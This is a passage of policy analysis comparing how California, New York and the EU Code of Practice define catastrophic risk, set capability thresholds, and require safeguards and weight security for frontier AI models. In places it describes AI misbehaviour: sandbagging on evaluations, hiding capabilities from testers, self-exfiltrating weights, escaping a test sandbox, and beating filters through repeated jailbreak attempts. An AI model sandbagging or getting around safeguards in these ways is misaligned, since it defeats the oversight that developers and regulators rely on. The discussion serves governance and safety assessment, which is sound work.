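These conditions do not require a single incident, so a harm can qualify by affecting millions of people slightly. The risk must also be specific to advanced models, which is the condition most likely to exclude it. If a small, old model can produce the same harm just as well, a signatory can argue that the risk is not systemic.

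*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that powerful capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for systemic risk, since otherwise the Act would treat a leading model with near-perfect guardrails as systemically risky. The paper is about classifying models, but its reasoning also applies to a signatory sorting through individual risks.

Measure 2.1 of the Code turns the definition into a procedure with two tracks. On one track, four risks are compulsory for every model. Appendix 1.4 describes them as follows:

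1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: risks from enabling "attacks or accidents" of these kinds. This includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or significantly increasing the impact they could achieve, at any stage from the design of a weapon to its use.
2. Loss of control: risks that people will no longer be able to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible causes include misalignment with human intent, deception, self-replication and power-seeking.
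3. Cyber offence: risks from enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical infrastructure. Lower barriers and greater impact count here too, for example through automated discovery of vulnerabilities.
4. Harmful manipulation: risks from enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets are "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers".

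On the other track, the signatory looks for further risks, starting from the five types in Appendix 1.1: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The appendix gives examples that signatories "will draw upon", including major accidents, public mental health, discrimination, privacy, the environment, economic security, democratic processes, concentration of power and non-consensual intimate images. The signatory uses these to compile a list of risks that its model could pose. It must take into account past incidents and near misses, what it knows about similar models, and relevant information from the AI Office or the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts.

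The signatory then analyses each candidate risk. Besides the three essential characteristics, Appendix 1.2.2 lists six others that contribute to a finding of systemic risk, including speed, irreversibility and the ability to set off other risks. Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of risk, from a model's ability to evade oversight to its number of users. The signatory then decides which candidates are systemic. For each of those, and for the four compulsory risks, it must write scenarios and carry out the full assessment.

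A signatory's chatbot might have 100 million European users, some of whom become dependent on it or have delusions that it reinforces. Appendix 1.1 gives public mental health as an example, so the risk goes on the list of candidates. The chatbot's reach suggests a significant impact, and the harm can clearly spread at scale. The signatory might still drop the risk, concluding that it is not specific to high-impact capabilities because older and weaker chatbots do the same damage. The AI Office could answer that a more capable model is more persuasive, remembers more and keeps people talking for longer.

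Two of the Code's recitals support the AI Office in such a dispute. Recital (i) calls for doubts about Appendix 1 to be resolved by a good-faith reading, in light of the probability and severity of harm. Recital (g) applies the precautionary principle where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment, and tells signatories to extrapolate from current trends in adoption and research. The AI Act also favours a wide reading. The list of systemic risks in its *Recital 110* is expressly not exhaustive and includes harmful bias, disinformation and a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city".

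### Five hard cases

**A criminal directs a cyberattack.** A gang uses a model to attack a payments company. Its members choose the target, read the model's output at every step and tell it what to try next. The attack destroys $3 billion worth of equipment and data. The state definition does not cover it, because clause (B) does not apply to an attack that humans supervised. Clause (C) does not apply either. If the gang used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's refusals, the attorney general might argue that the model had escaped its developer's control, but the clause requires the model to do the evading, and here the users did it. Finding (j) of SB 53 mentions "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" as a concern, and courts must construe the act liberally, but neither can easily override the explicit condition in (B). The July 2025 draft, which included models that "assist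 in a cyberattack", would have covered the attack.

The answer probably changes if the gang gives the model a single instruction, to break into any payments company it can, and leaves it to work alone. The gang has set the goal, but nobody is overseeing the model's conduct, so clause (B) plausibly applies. The state definition will therefore cover more criminal hacking as models come to need less direction. In the EU, Appendix 1.4(3) covers enabling an attack, so it makes no difference who directs it.

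**A campaign manipulates voters.** Operatives use a model to hold private conversations with five million voters, each tailored to the voter's fears, and change the result of an election. This is outside the state definition for two independent reasons. The campaign has not killed or injured anyone or damaged property, and persuasion is not among the three kinds of conduct in (c)(1). The second reason would still apply if riots after the election killed 60 people. Lawmakers had been warned about this kind of harm, since the committee's September analysis discusses at length persuasive chatbots and their danger to democratic institutions.

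Under the Code, the campaign is a clear example of harmful manipulation (Appendix 1.4(4)). An unintended bias towards one political party, arising from a model's training data, is harder to classify because "strategic distortion" suggests a purpose. The signatory would have to consider that bias on the open track, as a risk to democratic processes.

**A model commits a hundred thefts of $20 million each.** The model acts alone and steals $2 billion from a hundred companies over six months. Clause (B) applies because the model commits theft without human supervision. The total is twice the financial floor, but each theft is only 2% of it. The risk is therefore catastrophic only if the hundred thefts are "a single incident", and the deletion of "scheme, or course of conduct" is good evidence that they are not. The attorney general would have a better argument if the model had emptied all hundred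 accounts in one night through the same software flaw. New York's original act had no single-incident test, so the whole $2 billion could have counted under it.

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of rules that assess incidents one at a time, and notes that SB 53 has no provision for aggregating incidents. It contrasts this approach with DORA, the EU's digital resilience law for finance, whose rules require firms to aggregate incidents with the same root cause.

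The Code sets no minimum level of harm, but the thefts do not automatically fall under a specified risk. If the model hacked the companies, Appendix 1.4(3) probably applies. If it sent false invoices, the signatory would have to decide under Measure 2.1(1) whether the risk to economic security was systemic.

**A model repeats a textbook.** A user asks how a nerve agent affects the body, and the model gives the explanation found in any pharmacology textbook. Exclusion (c)(2)(A) excludes this from the state definition. The Code has no such exclusion, and signatories must assess CBRN risk in any case. But such an answer would rarely lower the barriers to entry "significantly".

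The two tests can give different results when a model makes public knowledge easier to use. For example, a model might find an obscure but freely available manual, translate it from Russian and read it aloud to an attacker who could never have found it. A developer in California could reasonably claim the exclusion, because the information is the same in substance as the public source. The EU test depends on how much the model helped the attacker, which may be a great deal. If the model also works out why the attacker's own experiment failed, the Californian exclusion no longer applies, because that advice is not publicly available.

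**A model evades control but harms no one.** During a test, a model copies itself to an outside server, where engineers find and delete it an hour later. Clause (C) describes this conduct. But the definition concerns the risk of a harm above the floors, so the escape is relevant only as evidence of what a similar escape could do. The framework must address that risk if the model could plausibly have brought down a hospital network, for example, but not if it was incapable of harm on that scale. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 suggests that developers will find it increasingly hard to say their models are incapable of such harm.

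Appendix 1.4(2) defines loss of control as humans being unable to direct or stop the model, and does not mention injury or damage. A signatory must therefore assess this risk even if it has not shown that loss of control could kill anyone, though the likely harm still affects whether the risk is acceptable.

### The case for a short list

The state legislatures attached penalties to their definition, so companies have a fair claim to know in advance what it covers. A short list with numerical thresholds lets them check, and it directs limited staff and testing time to the worst outcomes. Meta also cites the need for focus in defending its own choice of risks. In a passage of its framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), it says it concentrates on cybersecurity and on chemical and biological weapons to avoid spreading its efforts across "a wide range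 of theoretical risks". It also considers only outcomes whose effects are immediate or impossible to remedy, which is rather like the single-incident test.

Some evidence supported the choice of these harms. In 2025, the California governor's expert group found that evidence of CBRN and loss-of-control risks had grown within a few months, according to a press release on the State Senate's website that quotes the group. Other laws may still cover harms that frontier law omits. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes frontier rules as a layer on top of sectoral law, so that housing and consumer protection regulators can deal with discrimination and exploitation while the frontier rules stay narrow and cheap.

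The state definition sorts harms by mechanism, which is a poor guide to severity. It excludes a human-directed cyberattack that kills 10,000 people but includes a $1.1 billion theft by an unsupervised model. If the aim is to focus on the worst outcomes, the July 2025 draft did that better, at least for cyberattacks.

The numerical thresholds also provide less certainty than they seem to, because no developer can predict whether a future attack would injure 45 people or 55. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that developers should base their thresholds on expected harm, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, minus the harm that would happen without AI. By that measure, a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of 10,000 deaths amounts to 10 expected deaths a year. Forty separate accidents a year, each almost certain to kill one person, amount to about 40, yet only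 the first risk could be catastrophic under state law. Expected harm would be hard to write into a penalty clause because it depends on estimates that can be disputed, but developers already have to make similar estimates to decide whether a risk is "material".

### The case for an open list

An open list can include harms that nobody foresaw when the rules were written, and harms that emerge gradually. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that some AI risks build up through repeated everyday use, without any single event clearly breaking a rule. The incident-response paper gives two examples. The chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at its peak. About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Neither is a catastrophic risk under SB 53, because neither involves a single incident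 or any of the listed conduct, but a signatory can include both in its list of candidates. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that thresholds address compounding harm from smaller risks as well as single catastrophes.

However, the Code lets the signatory decide which of the further risks are systemic. A company could list thirty candidates, reject all of them as not specific to high-impact capabilities, and be left with the same four risks as everyone else. Diffuse harms are also hard to test for before release, so a duty to assess them could produce long documents that add little knowledge. No laboratory can observe in three weeks how a year of daily conversation affects a lonely teenager, and the paper on accumulative risks acknowledges that judging each piece of content separately cannot fully capture such effects.

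That objection is serious but incomplete, because a signatory's duties continue after release. It must monitor the model in use and take its findings into account the next time it identifies risks. It must also document its reasoning for the AI Office, which can compare thirty rejections with those of other signatories. Whether the open track adds anything in practice therefore depends heavily on how often the AI Office challenges a rejection.

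The case for certainty is also weaker in California than under a stricter law, because SB 53 does not forbid developers to create catastrophic risks. A wider definition of catastrophic risk would mostly require them to describe more. It would still increase their legal exposure, since they would have more promises to keep and could be penalized for misleading statements on more subjects.

California's yearly review of definitions is limited to which models and developers the act covers (§22757.14). It leaves out the definition of "catastrophic risk", so it is not designed to add harms to the list. New York's office is less restricted, because its annual reports, which begin in January 2028, must include any updates to the act that it recommends (§1422(7)).

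## Capability thresholds and risk tiers

Developers test their models for abilities that would make a catastrophe possible. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer treats a severe risk as possible and changes how it handles the model. To set one for biological weapons, a developer might start with a way the harm could happen, such as a novice trying to grow a dangerous virus. It then identifies which obstacle a model could remove, perhaps the novice's lack of practical skill in working out why an experiment failed. It chooses a test of that skill, such as a set of laboratory troubleshooting problems, and sets the score that counts as dangerous. A model that reaches the score gets stricter treatment, such as stronger filters or tighter security.

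An error at any of these steps affects the result. A harmless model may cross the threshold if the test problems are easier than real laboratory work, and a dangerous one may stay below it if the developer tests it without the tools an attacker would give it.

The training-compute threshold helps determine whether a law covers a model, and a developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins. A capability threshold determines how the developer treats a model that the law already covers, and applying it requires testing the model.

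A model can be far below the compute thresholds and still have abilities that worry people. ESM3, which designs proteins, took about 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the states'. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the EU's rules should cover it because Article 51 of the AI Act also applies to models with high-impact capabilities, regardless of compute. California and New York have no such provision, so they don't require a framework to apply any capability threshold to ESM3.

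### Thresholds in the state laws

California's SB 53 requires a developer's framework to address "defining and assessing thresholds" that the developer uses to identify whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk (§22757.12(a)(2), in AGORA's copy). New York's RAISE Act includes the same item and requires the framework to cover it in detail (§1421(1)(b), in the New York State Senate's text).

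Neither law specifies how many thresholds a developer must set, at what level, or with what metric or test. Under both, the thresholds "may include multiple-tiered thresholds", so a developer can set one or several.

A court would probably expect a framework to state a point at which the company's treatment of a model changes, even if experts decide whether the model has reached it. Item 3 requires the framework to cover mitigations based on the results of the assessments in item 2, which makes sense only if some result would change what the company does. A company that relies on its experts' judgement of each model might still argue that it has no thresholds to describe, because the laws refer to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer".

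The outcome is less clear for a company that sets its biological threshold at 99% on a very hard test. That threshold would miss many models that "could" pose a catastrophic risk, so the attorney general might argue that it does not do what item 2 describes. The company would answer that item 2 describes the purpose of thresholds and leaves their level to the developer. The company has the better argument, because the legislature could easily have required thresholds to be adequate and did not.

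The laws also do not clearly require a threshold for each kind of catastrophe. A framework with a threshold for biological weapons but none for autonomous cyberattacks would be an incomplete set of protocols for "catastrophic risks", but item 2 does not list which risks need a threshold.

A model's transparency report only has to include "summaries" of the risk assessments and their results (§22757.12(c)(2)), so a company can probably say that the model was below the threshold without giving the score.

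### Tiers and acceptance criteria in the Code

Measure 4.1 of the Code (Samwald et al.) requires signatories to define "systemic risk tiers" for each systemic risk they identify. The tiers must meet three conditions.

First, the signatory must define its risk tiers in terms of model capabilities. It may add other metrics, such as a model's propensities (what it tends to do rather than what it can do) or estimates of risk. So if a model could explain how to make a nerve agent but always refuses, it still has the capability, and its refusals count as a mitigation.

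Second, the tiers must be measurable. The Code doesn't define "measurable", but METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gives sample tiers in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). A model reaches the cyber tier when it can succeed half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. It reaches a tier for AI research when it can succeed half the time at machine-learning projects that take experts eight hours or more, or when it more than doubles researchers' speed.

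Third, at least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, so a signatory whose model reaches the top tier has to add another.

A signatory may use other criteria for a risk that tiers don't suit, unless the risk is one of the four specified systemic risks. For example, it could judge a risk to public mental health by the share of users who show signs of distress. Harmful manipulation is one of the four, so for that risk the signatory has to set a measurable level of capability.

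The signatory must describe how it uses its tiers to decide whether risks are acceptable, and must justify why this method ensures that they are. For example, a company might accept any model below its biological tier, and accept a model above it only with certain safeguards. It could justify this by citing a trial in which novices with a model just below the tier did no better at laboratory work than novices with a search engine.

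The signatory must also judge the overall risk. Suppose a company estimates a 3% yearly chance of catastrophe from each of four independent risks, and accepts up to 5% for any one of them. Each risk passes, but the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.97^4, or about 11.5%. The Code gives no method for combining risks, and Measure 3.4 allows estimates in words such as "moderate", so a company may have no numbers to multiply. METR suggests, as one possible method, an overall limit such as a 10% yearly chance that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

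Some frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which allow a company to consider going further when competitors release potentially unsafe models. Under such a clause, the company judges whether its model is more dangerous than those already available, rather than whether it is safe. At a meeting with signatories on 17 July 2026, the AI Office said that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. This restriction is sensible because Measure 4.1 requires the risk from the signatory's own model to be acceptable, and a competitor's release of an unsafe model doesn't show that it is.

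### The safety margin

A signatory may not simply compare a test score with a tier. It must build in a safety margin that is appropriate for the risk and takes three uncertainties into account:

- **The sources of risk may change.** For example, the model may become more capable after the assessment, through further training or better tools.
- **The assessment may be wrong.** The evaluators may not have drawn out the model's full ability, a failure called under-elicitation. The Code also mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments, so a company that has underestimated its last three models should allow for that.
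- **The mitigations may fail.** Users may find a way round a filter, or the model itself may subvert it.

The Code does not specify the size of the margin, so the signatory chooses it. Under Measure 7.2, the signatory's Model Report to the AI Office must describe the margin in detail and state the foreseeable conditions under which the signatory's case for accepting the risk would no longer hold. Neither state law mentions a margin.

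### Trigger points and forecasts

A full assessment takes weeks, and a model can change substantially between assessments. The signatory must therefore run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points that its Framework describes and justifies. Under Measure 1.2, it can define these trigger points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access or the tools the model can use, among other things. The lighter evaluations need not meet the Code's standards of rigour, but if a result is worrying, the signatory may have to assess the model more deeply or repeat the full process.

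METR's draft has the signatory retest a model each time its effective compute doubles. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in method. After a test at 10^25 operations, the signatory would test again at 2×10^25, 4×10^25 and 8×10^25. Other triggers for testing include the end of each phase of later training and the point just before the model gets new tools. METR leaves the justification for the signatory to fill in. A signatory could justify the doubling rule by showing that no single doubling had raised its earlier models' scores by more than its safety margin. A larger increase could take a model through a tier between two tests.

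The Framework must also forecast when the signatory will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached, and explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind the forecast. The forecast may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may draw on work with other companies. METR's template has blanks for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, which a company might fill in as March 2027, October 2027 and December 2028.

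The wording of the forecast requirement is awkward. A model slightly above a tier's level already "exceeds" that tier, and a company whose models have reached no tier has no highest tier to exceed. The forecast is useful only if it estimates when a model will enter the next tier, because the company needs to have the next set of safeguards ready by then. Recital (d) treats information about future developments as subject to change, so an honest forecast that proves wrong should not count against the company.

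### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. A company tests its new model on 200 laboratory problems and sets its threshold for biological-weapon assistance at 60%. The model solves 104 problems, or 52%. But the evaluators had only a few days to find good prompts and tools, and after the release of the company's last three models, outside researchers raised the original scores by 6, 9 and 10 points. With better prompts and tools, the new model might therefore score as high as 62%, above the threshold.

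| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | The Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the threshold | How the company approaches thresholds | The test, the score and the procedure, in detail | The 60% tier and how the company uses it to judge the risk |
| Reasons for choosing 60% | Not required | Not required | Required |
| The 10 hidden points | No duty to allow for them | No duty to allow for them | The safety margin must take them into account |
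| Conclusion from 52% | Below the threshold | Below the threshold | Not safely below the tier |

In California, the company may compare the model's score of 52% with its threshold of 60% without adjusting for weak elicitation. But if its framework promised to add 10 points for this, it would have to use 62%, because it must comply with its framework. The company could truthfully tell the public that "the model scored 52%, below our threshold of 60%", but saying that "the model cannot meaningfully help anyone to build a biological weapon" might be materially misleading if its own staff had estimated 62%.

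New York's law permits the same conclusion, but a detailed account of how the company assesses its threshold should include how long the evaluators work and what tools they give the model. An outside biologist could then see that the testing was weak, although the law would not require the company to improve it.

Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches what the attackers in the company's own risk scenarios could achieve, so a signatory cannot keep the weak test and add 10 points to the score. Suppose better prompts and some fine-tuning raise the score to 56%, and the evaluators think this still understates the model's ability by at most 2 points. The upper estimate is then 58%, below the tier. If the company plans to add a search tool next month that would raise the score by another 5 points, the estimate becomes 63%, and the company should treat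 the tier as reached.

The right margin depends on what chance of error the company will accept. In the first test, the model scored 52%. If the hidden amount is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 points, there is a 20% chance that the true score is at least 60%. Sampling error adds to the uncertainty, because a score of 52% on 200 problems has a 95% confidence interval of about 7 points either way. The Code sets no limit on the chance of error, but a 20% chance of misjudging a model that could help to kill thousands of people would be hard to justify to the AI Office.

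Once the company treats the tier as reached, it can keep the model but must have the mitigations that make the risk acceptable. It would also be wise to define a higher tier, perhaps at 80%, and forecast when the model will reach it. The text requires a tier that "has not been reached by" the model, and the company could argue that 60% still qualifies because the measured score is lower. That argument would be hard to reconcile with its decision to act as if the model had passed 60%.

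### How reliable the tests are

A test can show that a model has an ability more easily than it can show that the model lacks one. A model that solves laboratory problems without having seen the answers has shown the ability, but a failure may be due to a lack of ability, a poor prompt or a missing tool.

This problem has already affected releases. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Such results don't show clearly whether a model is above or below a threshold, and the companies treated that uncertainty as a reason for caution, as OpenAI later did with GPT-5.3-Codex. The Code's safety margin pushes signatories towards the same choice, while SB 53 would let a company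 write a framework that counts an unclear result as a pass.

Under METR's sample tier for chemical and biological weapons, a model is presumed dangerous if it performs about as well on biology tests as certain 2025 models whose developers had already taken precautions, unless better evidence, such as a laboratory study with human participants, shows otherwise. This makes the tier measurable, but any error in those developers' judgement carries over to it.

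Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A model that deliberately underperforms is "sandbagging". The Code's definition of deception includes a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms, and Appendix 3.2 requires techniques that minimise the risk of this.

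Sandbagging, when a model fails a test on purpose, makes a safety margin unreliable. In the invented example, the company based its 10-point margin on experience with earlier models, which presumably were not sandbagging. A model that was could hide 40 points as easily as 10, and the company could not predict this from the earlier models' results.

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) makes this argument more generally. A model that hides a property during testing can produce the same results as a model that never had it, so observing outputs cannot prove the property absent. The paper accepts that behavioural tests can show that a capability is present and can often support narrow bounds on what a model can do, but not that they can prove a model has no hidden objectives or is not deceiving its testers. A company that declares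 its model below a threshold relies on both kinds of claim, because it assumes that the model was trying to perform well on the tests.

Evidence from a model's internal activity may help detect deception. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which linear probes, simple classifiers that read this activity, caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They point out that independent verifiers usually lack the access needed to run such probes. This is less of an obstacle for developers, who have access to their own models. But a probe that works in the scenarios researchers have built may miss a form of concealment they did not think of, and Seth and Sankarapu consider these methods too immature to suffice on their own.

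The paper also argues that SB 53 presumes evidence that outsiders cannot obtain. But the statute only requires a company to describe how it assesses thresholds, and a company can do so truthfully while using a test that proves little. The paper's point is therefore more relevant to how much the public can learn about a model's safety from a company's compliance with SB 53 than to whether the company complies.

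Even a perfect measurement of a model's abilities would not show how much harm it could cause. METR warns that benchmark scores do not map clearly to the capacity for real-world harm. Its draft suggests tiers for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, but leaves the tier for harmful manipulation blank for companies to fill in. Researchers can measure how far a conversation with a model shifts people's opinions in an experiment. It is much harder to say how large a shift would let someone distort the beliefs of a large population, because the effect may fade within a week or spread from friend to friend. Signatories must still set a measurable tier. Some will pick a number that they cannot defend well, but the AI Office can then question it.

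### Who should set the thresholds

All three regimes let developers choose their own thresholds. The argument for leaving this to developers, that they know their models best and that the science changes faster than legislation, is strong here because tests become outdated. Once most models pass a test, a legal threshold tied to it no longer separates dangerous models from safe ones. An official biology test would also have to stay secret, or companies could train their models on it and attackers could study it.

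The main objection to letting developers set their own thresholds is that they have an interest in where those thresholds are set. A company whose next model is likely to score 61% has an incentive to believe that real danger starts at 70%, and neither California's nor New York's law requires it to explain the threshold it first chooses.

Setting a threshold also requires a judgement that technical knowledge cannot settle. A virologist can estimate what a model that scores 60% would let a novice do. The people who would catch the disease in an epidemic should decide what chance of one is tolerable, but a company decides for them when it picks a number. Competition also discourages caution, because a company that stops at 60% may lose customers to one that stops at 70%. Marginal-risk clauses suggest that companies expect this pressure. A common threshold would reduce it, at least among the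 companies that the law covers.

The Code requires providers to give reasons, and defenders of the present approach can reply that this already deals with self-interest. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) doubts that this is enough. She argues that the AI Office enforces the rules using definitions that it has little power over and cannot easily compare, and that providers do not have to disclose that they chose, for example, what counts as a conclusive evaluation or when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them.

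She overstates the lack of disclosure for signatories, who must justify their acceptance criteria, explain in the Model Report how they elicited the model's abilities, and keep records of key decisions to show the AI Office on request (Measure 10.1). Her point about comparison is stronger. Two companies may both use a threshold of 60%, but if one tests for three days with simple prompts and the other fine-tunes its model for a month, the first company's threshold is much more lenient. A shared set of categories would expose the difference.

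A regulator could instead set the tolerable level of risk and let developers choose the tests. A public body would then make the value judgement, while the people who know the models would make the technical choices. However, someone would still have to convert a test score of, say, 60% into a yearly probability of disaster, and nobody can yet do that with confidence. If the developer made the conversion, it would regain most of the control that the regulator had taken from it.

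The AI Office can influence thresholds without setting them. Martino Lena notes that the office can run its own evaluations under Article 92 of the AI Act and request corrective measures under Article 93. If it tested the model in the invented example with better tools and got 62%, it could use the company's own tier to challenge the company's conclusion. But it could test only as many models as its staffing allows, and a model that hid its abilities from the company might also hide them from the AI Office.

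## Mitigations, protection of model weights and the decision to proceed

When a model reaches a capability threshold, its developer can make it harder to misuse, make its weights harder to steal, or decide not to proceed with it. Frameworks in California, New York and the EU must all discuss these responses, but only the Code sets a standard for the safeguards and forbids signatories to proceed while the risk is unacceptable.

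### Safeguards against misuse

SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer approaches applying mitigations "based on the results" of its capability assessments (§22757.12(a)(3), in AGORA's copy). The RAISE Act repeats this requirement in §1421(1)(c). Neither law defines a mitigation or requires mitigations to be effective. But a company that applied the same filter to every model regardless of its assessment results would have little to describe under this requirement.

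The Code requires a signatory's Framework to describe in advance, at a high level, the safety and security mitigations that the signatory would need at each systemic risk tier (Measure 1.1, point 2(b)). For example, a signatory might plan to put output filters on any model in its lower biological tier, and to offer a model in the upper tier only to laboratories it has vetted. If it decides in launch week that a filter is enough for the upper tier too, it has to depart from its own plan.

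Measure 5.1 of the Code, in the text by Samwald and colleagues, requires the safeguards a signatory uses to be appropriate, which includes being "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The Code gives jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks as examples. In a fine-tuning attack, someone trains the model further so that it stops refusing.

A safeguard that works well against ordinary users may be weak against an attacker who keeps trying. If a filter blocks 99% of attempts to extract dangerous instructions and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99^100). After 300 tries the chance is 95%. If the company closes an account after ten blocked requests, the chance falls to about 10% per account. Real attackers learn from their failures and open new accounts, so the filter's success rate alone is a poor measure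 of how robust the safeguards are together.

The main examples of safety mitigations in Measure 5.1 are:

- **Filtering training data.** The developer removes harmful material before training, so that the model never learns from it.
- **Monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs.** A separate program typically reads requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones.
- **Changing the model's behaviour.** The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests or to give unhelpful answers to them.
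- **Staging access.** The developer starts with vetted users and admits more people as monitoring shows how they use the model. It may also hold back the downloadable weights at first.
- **Giving tools to others.** A developer might, for instance, help companies that sell synthetic DNA to recognise suspicious orders.

The list also includes emerging methods, such as quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour and defences against a model that subverts its own safeguards. A signatory may choose other methods.

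A company must take into account how it distributes the model when it chooses safety mitigations. If it keeps the weights on its own servers, it can filter every answer. If it publishes the weights, users can run the model on their own machines without the filter and train away its refusals. Filtering the training data remains more effective after publication, although a determined user could try to teach the model the missing material. Measure 5.1 sets the same requirement in both cases, but a company that publishes its weights has fewer ways to meet it.

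The signatory must also test its safeguards, and must test them more thoroughly the more its decision depends on them (Appendix 3.3). If a model is too weak to help a bioweapon maker, a light test of its filter may be enough. If only the filter makes the risk acceptable, the signatory must attack it with state-of-the-art techniques and estimate the probability that it will become less effective. The Model Report must describe every safety mitigation and its limitations, and compare the risk with mitigations in place to the risk from the fully elicited model, so the AI Office can see how much the mitigations reduce the risk (Measure 7.3).

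California requires only summaries in the transparency report, so a developer can probably write that it uses an output filter without revealing how often the filter fails. In New York, a detailed account of how the developer applies mitigations should at least explain which results lead to which safeguards, but the law doesn't set a minimum for how well the safeguards must work.

### Security for model weights

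Filters and account bans do not stop someone who steals the weights and runs the model elsewhere. Item 7 of SB 53 therefore requires the framework to describe how the developer secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by internal or external parties. New York's version is §1421(1)(g).

The phrase "unreleased model weights" is ambiguous, because "unreleased" could describe either the model or the weights. The better reading is that it describes the weights, because SB 53 defines "model weight" as a single term (§22757.11(k)). On that reading, the framework must cover the weights until the developer publishes them. Many developers sell access to a model while keeping its weights on their own servers, and under the other reading the framework could stop covering those weights on the day the model launched.

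Item 7 covers only modification and transfer, so it leaves out some kinds of intrusion. For example, an intruder might steal a login to an unfiltered internal version of a model and query it for a month without changing or copying anything. Commitment 6 of the Code covers unauthorised access as well as theft and unauthorised release, so signatories have to protect against this intruder too.

New York requires developers to describe their defences in detail, but a thorough public description would help attackers. Developers are allowed to make redactions for cybersecurity, so the public version may contain much less detail than the full one.

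#### The Security Goal

Neither state law requires a developer to specify which threat actors its security should stop. "Robust security" means little without that information, since defences that stop an amateur may not delay a professional gang. Under Measure 6.1, a signatory must define a Security Goal that names these actors, including non-state external threats, insider threats and any others it expects given its models' current and likely future capabilities.

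The Code's glossary describes non-state attackers as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. In addition to that budget, they already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks, but they start without access to the target.

The yardstick specifies the attackers' resources but not what they can achieve with them. As hacking tools improve, the same ten people can break through stronger defences, so a signatory may have to spend more each year to meet the same goal.

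The EU Code of Practice doesn't name foreign governments among the threat actors that a security goal must cover. But a company whose model could find unknown flaws in military software should expect intelligence agencies to want it, and would then have to include them as "other expected threat actors". That would be expensive, because Measure 6.2 requires defences that meet the goal, and a determined major state is far harder to stop than a gang. Signatories therefore have a reason to understate which threat actors they expect. The AI Office can challenge them, because they must set out in the Model Report what the goal is, how their defences meet it and how far those defences align with relevant standards or guidance, such as RAND's report on securing model weights.

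The Framework must describe, at a high level, the measures for mitigating systemic risk under the whole chapter. A signatory could therefore hardly leave security out, even though Measure 1.1 does not name the Security Goal among the Framework's contents.

#### The objectives in Appendix 4

Appendix 4 sets out what the defences must achieve, and pairs each objective with at least one measure.

| Part | Objectives | Examples of listed measures |
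|---|---|---|
| 4.1 General security | Keep intruders off the network; reduce the risk from phishing, malware and software flaws | Multi-factor authentication, email filtering, rules on removable drives, regular updates |
| 4.2 Unreleased weights | Account for every copy; prevent unauthorised copying, access and physical entry | A register of copies, 256-bit encryption, restricted entry to data centres |
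| 4.3 Interfaces to the weights | Limit which people and programs can reach the weights; make it harder to extract them | Access checks at least every six months, security reviews of code, limits on output rates |
| 4.4 Insider threats | Reduce the risk of theft and sabotage by staff or by models | Background checks, staff training, sandboxes, checks for tampering in training data |
| 4.5 Assurance | Confirm that the defences work; detect attacks and respond to them | Outside security reviews, simulated attacks, rewards for reporting flaws, a security team that monitors alerts |

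Limits on output rates work because model weights are very large files. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and no interface can send out more than 1 gigabyte an hour, a thief would need 2,000 hours to copy them through one interface, which gives the security team almost twelve weeks to notice.

A signatory must achieve the objectives but may replace the listed measures. For example, if background checks are unlawful in a country where it has staff, it could deny those staff access to the weights. It would have to justify the substitute in the Model Report. It may also introduce security in stages as a model becomes more capable, so an early version in training may need less protection than the finished model.

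#### The model as an insider

The Code's definition of insider threats covers hostile operations by humans or AI models with access to sensitive resources. A model in a developer's computing cluster may have such access. Like an employee, it can run code and read files, and it might copy its own weights to an outside server, which the Code calls self-exfiltration. Appendix 4.4 requires signatories to guard against self-exfiltration and sabotage by models, and lists sandboxes, isolated environments in which a model can run code, as a way to reduce the risk.

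In a multistate letter to OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) wrote that the company had failed to confirm that its test environment was isolated, and that its agent reached the internet through a software vulnerability. A signatory that builds a sandbox therefore also needs to obtain the assurance that Appendix 4.5 requires, for instance by having its own specialists try to break out first.

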